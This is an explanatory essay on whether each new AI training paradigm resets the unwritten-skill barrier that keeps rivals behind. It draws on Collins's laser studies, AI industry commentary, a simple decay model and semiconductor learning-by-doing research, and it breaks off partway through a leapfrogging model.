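# Whether Each New AI Training Paradigm Resets the Tacit Barrier to Catching Up

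## What is the tacit barrier, and what is a training paradigm?

A frontier AI model performs at or near the best level anyone has reached at the time. Building one takes specialised chips, a great deal of data and money, and people who know how to run the training. Only some of what those people know appears in papers and published code. The tacit barrier is the time a rival with plenty of chips and money still loses because its staff lack the leader's unwritten skill. This delay can last months.

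Researchers publish more recipes and better tools every year, which should lower the tacit barrier. But companies have changed how they train their best models at least twice since 2020, and each change may raise the barrier by requiring skills that nobody has yet written down. How long any company or country can expect to stay ahead depends partly on which effect is stronger.

### Where the idea comes from

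The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that people ride bicycles with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. They recognise a face without being able to list the features they go by. A medical student who has learned every symptom in the textbook must still practise at the bedside before the list is useful. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi put this in a phrase that became famous, "we can know more than we can tell". He thought such skill could be partly analysed. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skilled performance, and trainers can use the results, but the learner must still find the knack of combining the movements.

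Polanyi's examples are mostly about individuals. The classic empirical study of whether unwritten skill holds back whole laboratories is *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974). It followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, at a time when others had reached only about half that. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called "Origin", ran the first one in early 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days, so money can explain little of the trouble that newcomers had.

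Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded after Origin had visited and telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a long period. Respondents described two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the device, and both failed. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

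Part of the reason is that the teachers did not know what mattered. A scientist at Origin could see only from past experience that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, a property that everyone then thought insignificant. The source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

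This evidence covers one device and a small set of laboratories, and Collins warned that the case was unusually favourable to his thesis. The field was new, so scientists had not learned the relevant skills during their training. His warning suggests a hypothesis about resets, that unwritten skill may matter most when a technique is young. His footnotes also limit the finding. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin on the more advanced version of the laser, so a strong rival could make most of the progress by itself. Written instructions also improved, and a later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build from it, but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances.

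### Unsayable, unwritten or secret

People use the word "tacit" loosely. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the term in the hope of making its use more precise. A workable starting definition, from *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), is that tacit knowledge passes between scientists through personal contact and that they either cannot set it out in words and diagrams or have not done so. Knowledge that scientists cannot set out is very different from knowledge they have not yet set out, and both are often confused with knowledge they keep secret.

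Nobody can put certain skills into words. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) divides this kind of knowledge into somatic knowledge, which lies in the body, such as how to balance, and collective knowledge, which belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language. Somatic knowledge can hardly matter much to people who train models at a keyboard. Collective knowledge might, if the members of a team share a sense of what counts as a promising result but none of them could explain it.

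Other skills are unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write them down, or because the person who has them does not realise that anyone else needs telling. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he writes that it is tacit "for no deep reason", and people can make it explicit a piece at a time. Looking back after almost forty years, he judged that a lot of what the laser builders in his 1974 study had failed to learn from paper was of this kind. For example, the instructions could have covered the transformer once somebody knew that it mattered.

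Laboratories also keep some of their written recipes secret. The laser builders withheld information too, by showing visitors only part of the apparatus or by answering questions without volunteering anything. One told Collins that he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins classes secrets as relational tacit knowledge, since an outsider can get them only by dealing with the person who holds them. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that this category makes it unclear where the tacit stops and the explicit starts. For the study of AI, it is cleaner to exclude secrets, because a document on a locked server is explicit to anyone who can open it. Tacit knowledge here means skill that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down.

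The separation matters because different events remove each obstacle. A leaked file quickly ends a secret. Skill that is merely unwritten stops being an obstacle once someone writes it up, and that someone may be a competitor with its own reasons to publish. Skill that nobody can put into words spreads only when people who have it move, or through practice. From outside, the three look much the same, because in each case a rival has the chips, tries, and falls short. Collins concedes that the kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike even to the learner. So a follower's long delay in matching a leader does not by itself show that tacit knowledge caused the delay.

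Codification means turning unwritten skill into papers, code, tools or products that others can use. Collins lists four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. Contact between scientists can bring out details that one side had not thought to mention. Better theory can reveal which habits mattered. Someone can package the procedure into a ready-to-use device. Finally, the skill can spread from person to person, without being codified, until enough people have it.

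His own case is an example of that route. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck, and laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not match the measurement. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague twice came to work in Glasgow. In June 1999 they succeeded, and one of them then repeated the result at Stanford without a Russian present. Missing skill caused only part of the delay, since some Western scientists had doubted the Russian figures. Still, the barrier had lasted two decades, and it fell within about a year of the first visit because people travelled. Hiring could transfer tacit skill between AI companies in the same way.

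### Where an AI company keeps what it knows

The closest thing to an inventory of such knowledge in AI is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, an American research institute. It draws on a literature scan and work with twenty experts to examine how a company might protect its "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It describes these insights by several properties, three of which matter most here.

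One way insights differ is in where they are held: in code, design documents, slides for management, the trained model, or only in experts' heads. The same insight is often held in several of these places. A training recipe, for example, can exist as code, internal documentation and what its developers know, so it can be partly secret and partly tacit.

Training advances also differ in whether outsiders can observe them. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model, but the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, was plain to everyone once such a model was on sale. Just knowing that an approach works helps a follower. A physicist told Collins that nobody who had tried to build a helium-neon laser would believe it could work, but "Once you know it will go you can do it."

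The third is shelf life, which depends on how soon something better replaces the insight and how soon somebody else finds it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for weeks and others possibly for years.

They also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard. Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer design used in today's language models, is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation. But a stolen recipe helps only an actor with the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, so part of the tacit barrier remains after a theft. The framework misses knowledge that a company doesn't know it has, and so can't classify or lock up. In the laser study, for example, nobody would have thought to list the inductance of an electrical transformer.

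### Three paradigms, one on top of another

A training paradigm is the main thing that companies are scaling up at a given time. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described how paradigms shift in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay that argued for tighter American controls on chip exports. He wrote that every so often, the thing that companies scale changes somewhat, or they add a new type of scaling to the process.

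Pretraining means training a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. According to Amodei, pretraining was the main thing being scaled from 2020 to 2023. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) dates the start of the era of ever larger models and datasets to 2012.

Reasoning RL is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out its reasoning. It became a focus of scaling in 2024, and OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1-preview, that September. It spread across the industry in 2025, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it that year's "de facto new major stage" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

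Agentic training applies reinforcement learning to tasks in which the model uses tools and acts over many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. Each task needs an environment, which consists of the task itself, the software it runs in, and the check that scores the result. This paradigm is harder to date. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the first convincing agent built on a language model. That makes 2025 a fair date for the results, though the training behind them must have begun earlier.

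None of these stages replaced the one before. Reasoning RL starts from a pretrained model, and Raschka (2025) writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that pretraining remains "the required foundation for everything". Reasoning models also still go through a great deal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method that tunes a model to people's preferences (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But the stages do compete for computing power. In another passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that reasoning RL had used computing power meant for pretraining, so models in 2025 were similar in size but had much longer reinforcement learning runs.

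Training stages accumulate, so a follower needs the old skill as well as the new. Published recipes may be lowering the pretraining part of the barrier while a later stage adds a new part, so the total barrier could rise or fall.

Sources also differ on how many shifts there have been. Beyond the continued growth of pretraining, Raschka names a new focus for each year: human feedback in 2022, cheap fine-tuning in 2023, an intermediate phase called mid-training in 2024, and reasoning RL in 2025. Someone using that list would look for a small reset every year, rather than the couple of large ones that the three-stage version suggests.

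### Resetting the barrier and resetting the lead

A new paradigm resets the barrier if well-resourced rivals take longer to catch up because they have to learn skills that nobody has written down. It resets the lead if somebody moves ahead. People tend to confuse the two, but either can happen without the other.

OpenAI moved ahead in reasoning RL in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Amodei, who runs a competitor and was judging from outside, thought R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1 and probably cost very little to make, given the strong pretrained model DeepSeek already had. If he was right, the lead had reset and the tacit barrier had hardly risen, at least for a company already good at pretraining. Amodei calls this early phase of a new paradigm the "crossover point", when raising spending on the new stage from $0.1 million to $1 million brings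 huge gains and several companies can produce good models. He expected it to pass quickly as budgets for that stage grew towards hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. A gap that reopened for that reason would come from money and chips, and would be little evidence of a difference in unwritten skill.

The tacit barrier can also rise without changing how the leading companies' models rank. If those companies all work out a new method within the same few months, through their own experiments or by hiring one another's staff, the ranking would stay the same, but a newcomer would have more to learn than it had a year earlier.

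Leads can also arise for reasons unrelated to skill. Military classification was a major reason Origin had the TEA laser to itself for the first two years. A follower can also narrow a gap without learning how the leader did it, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Catch-up time, the months between a leader reaching some level of performance and a follower reaching it, is the easiest quantity for outsiders to measure. It depends on chips, money, secrecy and copying as well as tacit knowledge, so a change in it is evidence about the tacit barrier only to the extent that those other factors stayed the same.

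## What do the rival views claim and predict?

Writers on AI competition rarely separate unwritten skill from money, chips and secrecy, so their views on the tacit barrier take some interpretation. One view, steady erosion, is that the barrier keeps shrinking as tools and recipes mature, whatever happens to training methods. Another, the reset view, is that it jumps whenever the method changes. A third is that a change of method removes the leader's advantage in skill, because the leader has had no more practice at the new method than anyone else. A fourth is that skills accumulate, so a follower must master every earlier stage as well as the new one. These views overlap, and some people hold two of them at once.

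### Steady erosion

The view that the barrier erodes steadily is easiest to defend if most training skill applies across methods. Engineers who have learned to keep thousands of chips busy, and to notice early that a run is going wrong, can do the same with a new method. Researchers also change jobs, software takes over work that used to need an expert, and rivals learn what is possible from each finished model. All of this continues when companies add a training stage. A new paradigm brings new things to learn, but perhaps too few to outweigh what followers pick up in the meantime.

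*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, comes close to this position. It models which actors would find it worthwhile to acquire a dangerous AI capability. It starts from the observation that a capability usually gets cheaper to copy after a leading developer demonstrates it, because chips improve, algorithms need less computing power and know-how spreads. But this concerns the cost of copying a fixed capability, so a follower could reproduce last year's best model more cheaply every month without narrowing its gap with the leader.

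*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models a frontier that keeps advancing, but that developers with small budgets eventually reach because better hardware, algorithms and data benefit everyone. If leading companies kept their own advances to themselves, the followers' progress could slow substantially, but they would still catch up eventually as long as shared progress did not stop completely. This long-run result would be compatible with even large resets of the tacit barrier.

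*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) offers some evidence on how much company-specific know-how matters. It compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It used a regression to divide the differences in score among computing power, progress shared by the whole field, the developer, and everything else. At the frontier, computing power explained 80–90% of the differences. The developer mattered much more among smaller models, where some companies got up to 61 times as much out of the same computing power as others.

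This suggests that the tacit barrier at the frontier is small, but it is weak evidence about paradigm shifts. Mertens and colleagues estimated computing power from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, which is a poor guide to the effort spent on reinforcement learning. The best model in their final period was GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model. When they repeated the analysis on a mathematics test, the developer mattered somewhat more, and they suspect that some companies had targeted mathematics. The developer effect also includes private datasets and secret methods, so it is only a loose upper bound on unwritten skill.

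### A reset at each shift

By the time a company releases the first model of a new kind, its staff have spent months on failed experiments that outsiders haven't heard about. Rivals learn from the release that the method works, but they get few details and have to repeat many of the failures. If this is right, the tacit barrier rises sharply at each shift and falls again as people change jobs and papers appear. Collins's laser study, which dealt with a new field, is consistent with this view.

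Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a very large reset in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, three months before o1-preview. He began by arguing that companies would hit a "data wall" when they ran out of useful text for pretraining, and that more chips would not produce a better model after that. The leading laboratories were trying to get past the wall with reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a system improves by competing against itself) and synthetic data (training material that models generate).

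Aschenbrenner argued that pretraining had spread easily because everyone published until a couple of years earlier. The main idea and many of the details were public, so the quality of a company's models depended mostly on how much money it had raised and how big its clusters were. The leaders had since stopped publishing, and academics were contributing little. He therefore expected the next inventions to give a few American laboratories an advantage worth 10 or 100 times as much computing power, or more. Chinese companies would be stuck at the data wall unless the inventions leaked, and he thought a leak likely if security did not improve greatly within 12 to 24 months.

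Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about secrets. He compared AI laboratories with trading firms whose staff could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, and thought many key AI methods could be passed on just as easily. Knowledge that a competitor can learn in an hour is hardly tacit. His forecast about China also went wrong at the first new paradigm, since DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. A defender could reply that the secrets must have leaked, but the same could be said of almost any competitor that catches up quickly.

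*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) contains a more cautious version of this view. If innovation becomes the key input for new kinds of frontier AI, the spread of ideas will limit how quickly companies catch up. But news of improvements seems to leak quickly, and researchers have replicated breakthroughs with little information about how they worked.

People who expected resets in 2026 mostly expected short ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between open-weight and closed models "moves in cycles". A frontier company jumps ahead by finishing some promising research, then other companies work out the key advances and catch up. Cloutier and colleagues say that o1 reset the gap, but that followers have closed it in about half the time in each successive era. They leave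 open how much of each gap comes from unwritten skill, and they count distillation among the ways followers close it.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", with the focus of benchmarks moving every 12 to 18 months. He adds that once a cheap open model can do a task well enough, customers have less reason to pay for an expensive one, so the leading companies need to keep moving the frontier somewhere else.

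Followers also have to change how they keep up, so they have something new to learn each time. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories pay enormous sums for new reinforcement learning environments, and followers, often in China, later buy them at a steep discount. But these environments contain skill that somebody has already codified.

Yao Shunyu, a researcher at the Chinese company Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, sees the main difficulty as exploring a new paradigm before anyone has shown that it works. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translated transcript of a January conference in Beijing, Yao said that pretraining is very hard, but that Chinese teams can basically figure out a method within a few months or so once others have proved it works. Yao said they are less willing to explore something like continual learning, where nobody knows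 whether it can be done. If Yao is right, each new paradigm would give the pioneer a new lead, but the tacit barrier to catching up would stay low.

### A level field

Amodei's crossover point is a limited, temporary levelling between companies that follows from the shape of the scaling curve. Each tenfold increase in training spending brings a roughly similar improvement. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. At the bottom of a new curve, any serious company can pay for the next tenfold increase, so companies are level only while the new stage is cheap.

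Amodei wrote that several companies can produce good reasoning models "as long as they're starting from a strong pretrained model". He thought that V3, the pretrained model underneath DeepSeek's R1, was the real innovation and that R1 was much less interesting as engineering. V3 improved how a model manages its stored calculations on earlier text. It also took further a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model at a time. Amodei estimated that V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. DeepSeek also reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. So R1 shows that a company already close behind in pretraining could move quickly to reasoning models, but it gives little reason to think that a newcomer could.

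Soon after the essay, Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that many companies would make models like DeepSeek's very cheaply, while several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones. He had an interest in this conclusion, since the essay argues for controls that would stop Chinese companies from buying the chips. Any wide gap that opened has not lasted. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI.

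Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, made a related case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He was explaining why the $3 billion he had raised was enough to compete with far richer companies. When every company works within the same paradigm, he argued, computing power becomes one of the main differences between them, but testing a different idea takes much less of it. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

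Patel objected that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. He also pointed out that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing power. Sutskever agreed about the transformer but replied that large companies split their research budgets among many projects.

Amodei and Sutskever both argue from cost, one from the cost of early progress and the other from the cost of testing an idea. Neither makes the stronger claim that a new paradigm resets everyone's unwritten skill to zero. That is an inference from their arguments, and there is good reason to doubt it, because whoever develops a paradigm has usually practised it for months before rivals know that it works. The rivals may start level with each other, but they start behind the pioneer. Epoch AI notes in *Keeping Up with the GPTs* that modern language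 models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of computing power.

### Accumulation

A company that enters in 2026 has more training stages to learn than one that entered in 2022, as Lambert's comparison of published recipes shows. To make GLM-5, released in February 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu started with a pretrained base model, fine-tuned it on worked examples, and then ran separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general behaviour. If a company is bad at any of these stages, the finished model will be worse. On this view, the size of a reset depends on the rival, because a company that is already good at the earlier stages has only the new one to learn, while a newcomer has to learn them all.

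But the number of stages in a recipe is a poor measure of how many skills it requires. Kimi K2.5, released a month before GLM-5, had a single joint round of reinforcement learning covering coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks. Companies can merge stages as they understand them better, and can probably do without some of the skills too.

No one seems to have argued in 2025 or 2026 for accumulation as a general rule about the tacit barrier. The view is an inference, mainly from such recipes and from Amodei's condition about pretrained models. Yao Shunyu gave it some support at the Beijing conference. He said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that a research culture and a shared understanding take time to build, that OpenAI had started on this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, and that leaderboards hardly capture the difference. He also thought that much of the gap might be a matter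 of time, which sounds more like erosion.

Google DeepMind has made a similar argument about the field as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety plan that assumes the current paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future, partly because it has a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital over any alternative. Companies have built infrastructure for today's methods that a new paradigm could not use as efficiently. Universities and companies have also trained a large workforce in the relevant skills. Coursera, an online course provider, counted 6.8 million enrolments in AI-related courses in 2023.

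However, Shah and colleagues' "current paradigm" is very broad. It covers large-scale learning and search, including reinforcement learning and agents that use tools, so both reasoning RL and agentic training fall inside it. They are therefore comparing deep learning with some future rival to it. Their argument implies that experience should carry over from one stage of deep learning to the next, but not that this experience favours the leading company, because a follower can hire from the same workforce, and what millions of people learn from online courses is by definition codified. If a paradigm did arrive from outside deep learning, much of the old expertise might lose its value, and economists have modelled how followers can then overtake leaders.

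### A model of decaying delays

A simple model makes the differences between these positions easier to see. Let aₖ be the delay, in months, that a well-resourced rival suffers over training stage k when that stage first appears, at month sₖ. Let hₖ be the number of months in which this delay halves. If the delays add up, the tacit barrier at month t is

T(t) = Σ aₖ × 2^(−(t − sₖ) / hₖ)

where the sum covers every stage that has begun.

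Suppose pretraining starts with an 18-month delay that halves every year. The delay falls to 9 months after one year and 4.5 after two. If a new stage then adds 8.5 months, the total rises to 13. These numbers are illustrative. Cloutier and colleagues did find that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but that is the total catch-up time, which includes any delay left over from pretraining and the effects of money and chips.

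In this example the barrier nearly triples at once but stays below the original 18 months. People could read this as a reset, based on the jump, or as erosion, based on the lower second peak. How long the increase lasts depends on how fast the new delay shrinks. If the new delay also halves every year, the total takes about 18 months to return to 4.5 months. If the new delay halves every six months, the total falls below 4.5 months within a year.

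The barrier also depends on how often the shifts come. Suppose each new stage adds 8.5 months and every delay halves yearly. If a stage arrives every two years, the barrier settles into a cycle between about 11 months and 3. If one arrives every year, the cycle runs between 17 months and 8.5. Lambert's 12 to 18 months between changes of focus would put AI closer to the faster cycle, but only if every change demanded that much new skill, which seems unlikely.

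Adding the delays assumes that a follower learns the skills one after the other. If separate teams can learn pretraining and the new stage at the same time, the total delay is the longer of the two, which in the example is 8.5 months instead of 13. A new stage with a delay of only 3 months would add nothing to the total, because the follower would still need the remaining 4.5 months to catch up on pretraining.

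Amodei's condition suggests that a follower learns pretraining before reasoning RL, since reasoning RL needs a strong pretrained model to work on. But a follower can practise RL on somebody else's open-weight model while it improves its own pretraining. A company's total delay is therefore probably between the larger of the two delays and their sum. It will be closer to the sum if the company has few experienced people, because the same staff have to learn both skills.

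The positions imply different values in the model. Each new aₖ is too small to interrupt the decline for long under steady erosion, but large under a reset. Under accumulation, each new delay adds to the old ones, at least for a company that has not yet worked them off. Levelling is harder to fit into the model because it requires the old delays to stop mattering and the new one to start near zero.

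*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal study of agreements to restrain AI development, models a follower that advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month as knowledge spreads. If nothing else changed the gap, a fraction of about 6% would halve it in a year. Because the fraction is fixed, the equation cannot represent a new paradigm that temporarily makes the leader's knowledge harder to pick up.

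### Telling the positions apart

Three observations would help distinguish the positions: how large the first gap is after a shift, how quickly it closes, and whether the same companies lead afterwards.

| Position | First gap after a shift | Closing speed | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | No larger than the gap just before | Steady or increasing | Mostly the same companies, by smaller margins |
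| Reset | Clearly larger than the gap just before | Slow at first, then faster as the method spreads | Whoever developed the new method |
| Level field | Small or absent | The gap may widen later as spending grows | Possibly a newcomer |
| Accumulation | Larger for companies that are weak at earlier stages | Slower for those companies | Companies already strong at earlier stages |

The first gap is the easiest of these to misread. Outsiders measure it from when the pioneer releases a model, but the pioneer may have had the method for a year by then, so a late release makes the gap look small even if rivals took a long time to learn the method. Impressions can mislead too. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned the Beijing conference that a run of strong open releases had made some people think China had overtaken the United States, when the gap might still be widening.

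How fast the gap closes does little to distinguish steady erosion from a reset, because both views predict that it will close. Speed is more useful for testing Amodei's view, which predicts that a small gap should grow as the new stage becomes expensive. Even then, an observer would have to know what each company spent before attributing the gap to money or skill.

Leadership has changed hands at least once. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic never competed for the top of the leaderboards in the reasoning era, yet it was the first to get an agentic product right. That counts against the idea that one company's head start lasts through every stage. But Anthropic was already good at pretraining, and so was DeepSeek when it made R1, so neither case distinguishes a reset from accumulation. A better test would be a well-funded company with little pretraining experience that starts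 from a downloaded open-weight model. If it reached the frontier of a new stage as quickly as the established companies, that would be strong evidence against accumulation.

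## Did skill carry over between technology generations in other industries?

Companies have changed the main method of training frontier AI models only two or three times, which is too few to show whether skill usually carries over. The chip industry offers more cases, because chip makers have released a new generation of products every few years since the 1970s, often with newcomers competing against experienced firms. Economists have estimated how much experience with one generation helped a firm make the next.

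These studies measure learning by doing, the fall in a producer's costs as it gains experience. Learning by doing is broader than tacit knowledge, because firms write down some of what they learn.

### Seven generations of memory chips

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied DRAM, the chips used as a computer's working memory. Their quarterly data covered 32 firms from 1974 to 1992 and seven generations of chips, from the 4K, which stores about 4,000 bits, to the 16M, which stores about 16 million. Experience matters a great deal in making DRAM, because as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a generation, and practice can reduce that share to below 10%.

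Irwin and Klenow knew the market price and how many chips each firm shipped, but not what the chips cost to make. They inferred costs from a model of competition in which firms with lower costs win larger market shares. They then measured a firm's experience with a generation as

E = Q + s × R

where Q is the number of chips the firm has made, R is the number its rivals have made, and s is how much a rival's chip counts compared with one of the firm's own. Costs fell by about 20% each time E doubled. The average value of s was about 0.3, whether the rival was domestic or foreign, so a firm learned roughly three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one.

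Rivals' experience still matters because there is so much of it. Suppose firms have made 20 million chips of some generation, 8 million of them at the leading firm. The leader's experience is 8 + 0.3 × 12 = 11.6 million chips, and a newcomer that has made none starts with 0.3 × 20 = 6 million. If the two firms are otherwise alike, the newcomer's costs begin about 24% above the leader's. If firms learned nothing from each other, the newcomer's costs would still be almost double the leader's after it had made a million chips. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how knowledge passed between firms, but they mention joint ventures, job changes and exchanges between engineers as possible ways.

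To test for carry-over between generations, they also counted a firm's previous-generation chips towards its experience. The older chips had a clear effect in only two of seven cases. For a firm making 16K chips, each 4K chip it had made counted about 36% as much as a 16K chip. For a firm making 1M chips, each 256K chip counted about 13% as much as a 1M chip. Most of the other effects were close to zero. The estimate for the step from 16K to 64K was large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

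Entry patterns also suggest that experience with earlier chips was not essential. Seven firms that had never made DRAM entered the market with the 64K chip, while five others left. Four more entered with the 256K chip, and three left.

So a DRAM leader lost much of its advantage when a new generation arrived, and whoever started early on the new chip could build a new lead. This fits each generation resetting the competition better than it fits skill accumulating across generations. But the regressions may have missed some carry-over because they gave each firm its own baseline cost, partly to allow for earlier research spending. If a firm had become generally better at making chips over several generations, some of that ability could have been counted in its baseline instead of as carry-over.

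### One generation back, but not two

The evidence is different for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power and that users can erase and reprogram. In *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, Gruber (1998) found that learning across EPROM generations was "pervasive" and suggested that it could explain why Intel kept its lead through a series of them. However, a firm that always enters early might keep leading even if little of its old experience carries over. In an earlier model, Gruber linked the regular pattern of market shares across chip generations to when each firm chose to enter.

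Researchers disagree about DRAM too. Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, found substantial carry-over from the 64K chip to the 256K chip, where Irwin and Klenow had found none. Doubling a firm's past output of 64K chips lowered the cost of its 256K chips by 12.7%, while doubling its output of 256K chips lowered that cost by 20.9%.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that Irwin and Klenow added old and new chips together into a single stock of experience, while Siebert let each have its own effect on costs. If so, the finding of weak carry-over depends heavily on the choice of formula. Siebert's main innovation, allowing for firms that hold back one chip to protect their sales of another, can't explain the disagreement, because the carry-over figure was 12.2% even without it.

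The evidence is more consistent on how long experience lasts. Siebert found no benefit from experience two generations back. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing*, found that manufacturers with experience of the previous generation were more likely to adopt a new production process, but experience with older generations made no detectable difference. In chips, at least, a newcomer apparently only needs to make up for the last generation, which counts against the idea that skill accumulates over many stages.

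The most recent estimates cover processors and other chips, but not memory. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used more than 17,000 survey responses from 2004 to 2019 by companies that design chips and pay others to make them. The estimated learning rate depended on whose experience counted:

| Experience included | Fall in cost when experience doubles |
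|---|---|
| The manufacturer's own output of the same technology | 4.5% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also foreign output of the same technology | 22.3% |

In the fullest version, a chip that a manufacturer made with one of its other technologies counted 18% as much as one it made with the technology in question, and a foreign manufacturer's chip counted 14% as much. Foreign output was often more than seven times a manufacturer's own, so it probably contributed more in total.

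Goldberg and colleagues inferred the foreign effect mostly from prices. Taiwan and Japan usually introduced a technology at high prices, which then fell quickly, while countries that followed started at lower prices. The followers seem to have skipped some of the expensive early learning, but temporary subsidies could also produce low starting prices. The data also identify only each factory's country, so each country has to count as one manufacturer. The followers may have learned through shared customers and equipment suppliers, who carry knowledge from one factory to another, though manufacturers can choose to cut off some of this exchange.

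### When experts decide not to switch

A leader can also fall behind because it sticks with what it knows. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, modelled a single producer who learns how best to run a technology by using it. Practice raises output towards a ceiling, and further growth requires a better technology. Only part of the old expertise applies to the new technology, and a bigger leap loses more of it. The prospect of a temporary drop in output can keep the producer from switching.

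A simplified example with invented numbers shows who is most likely to be put off switching. Suppose maximum output is 100 with the old technology and 120 with the new one. An expert loses 5% of the maximum through imperfect knowledge of the old technology and so produces 95, while a novice loses 50% and produces 50. After a switch, each producer's percentage loss is half what it was, plus 30 percentage points for unfamiliarity with the new technology.

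- The expert now loses 2.5 + 30 = 32.5% and produces 120 × 0.675 = 81.
- The novice now loses 25 + 30 = 55% and produces 120 × 0.45 = 54.

Switching technologies would lower the expert's output from 95 to 81 and raise the novice's from 50 to 54. If both care mainly about the near future, only the novice switches. With practice, the novice can then approach 120, while the expert stays below 100.

In this example, the expert is still far ahead of the novice immediately after a switch, by 81 to 54. The expert loses the lead only by refusing to change. OpenAI, already strong in pretraining, adopted reasoning RL when it came along. A leading AI company could still make the expert's mistake with a later method, especially one that performs worse at first.

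### How a follower country overtakes

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, build a similar mechanism into a two-country model. They assume that knowledge gained from experience is "hard to codify and is transmitted largely through personal contact". In the model, this knowledge spreads among firms within a country but does not cross the border, so the tacit barrier between countries is complete.

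In the model, Britain and the United States have workforces of equal size and can grow food equally well. Productivity in manufacturing rises with a country's experience, quickly at first and then more slowly. Britain starts far ahead and makes all the manufactured goods, while America grows all the food. Practice then widens Britain's lead. Consumers spend a fixed share of their income, μ, on manufactured goods, which makes British wages μ/(1 − μ) times American wages. If μ is 0.6, British wages are 1.5 times as high.

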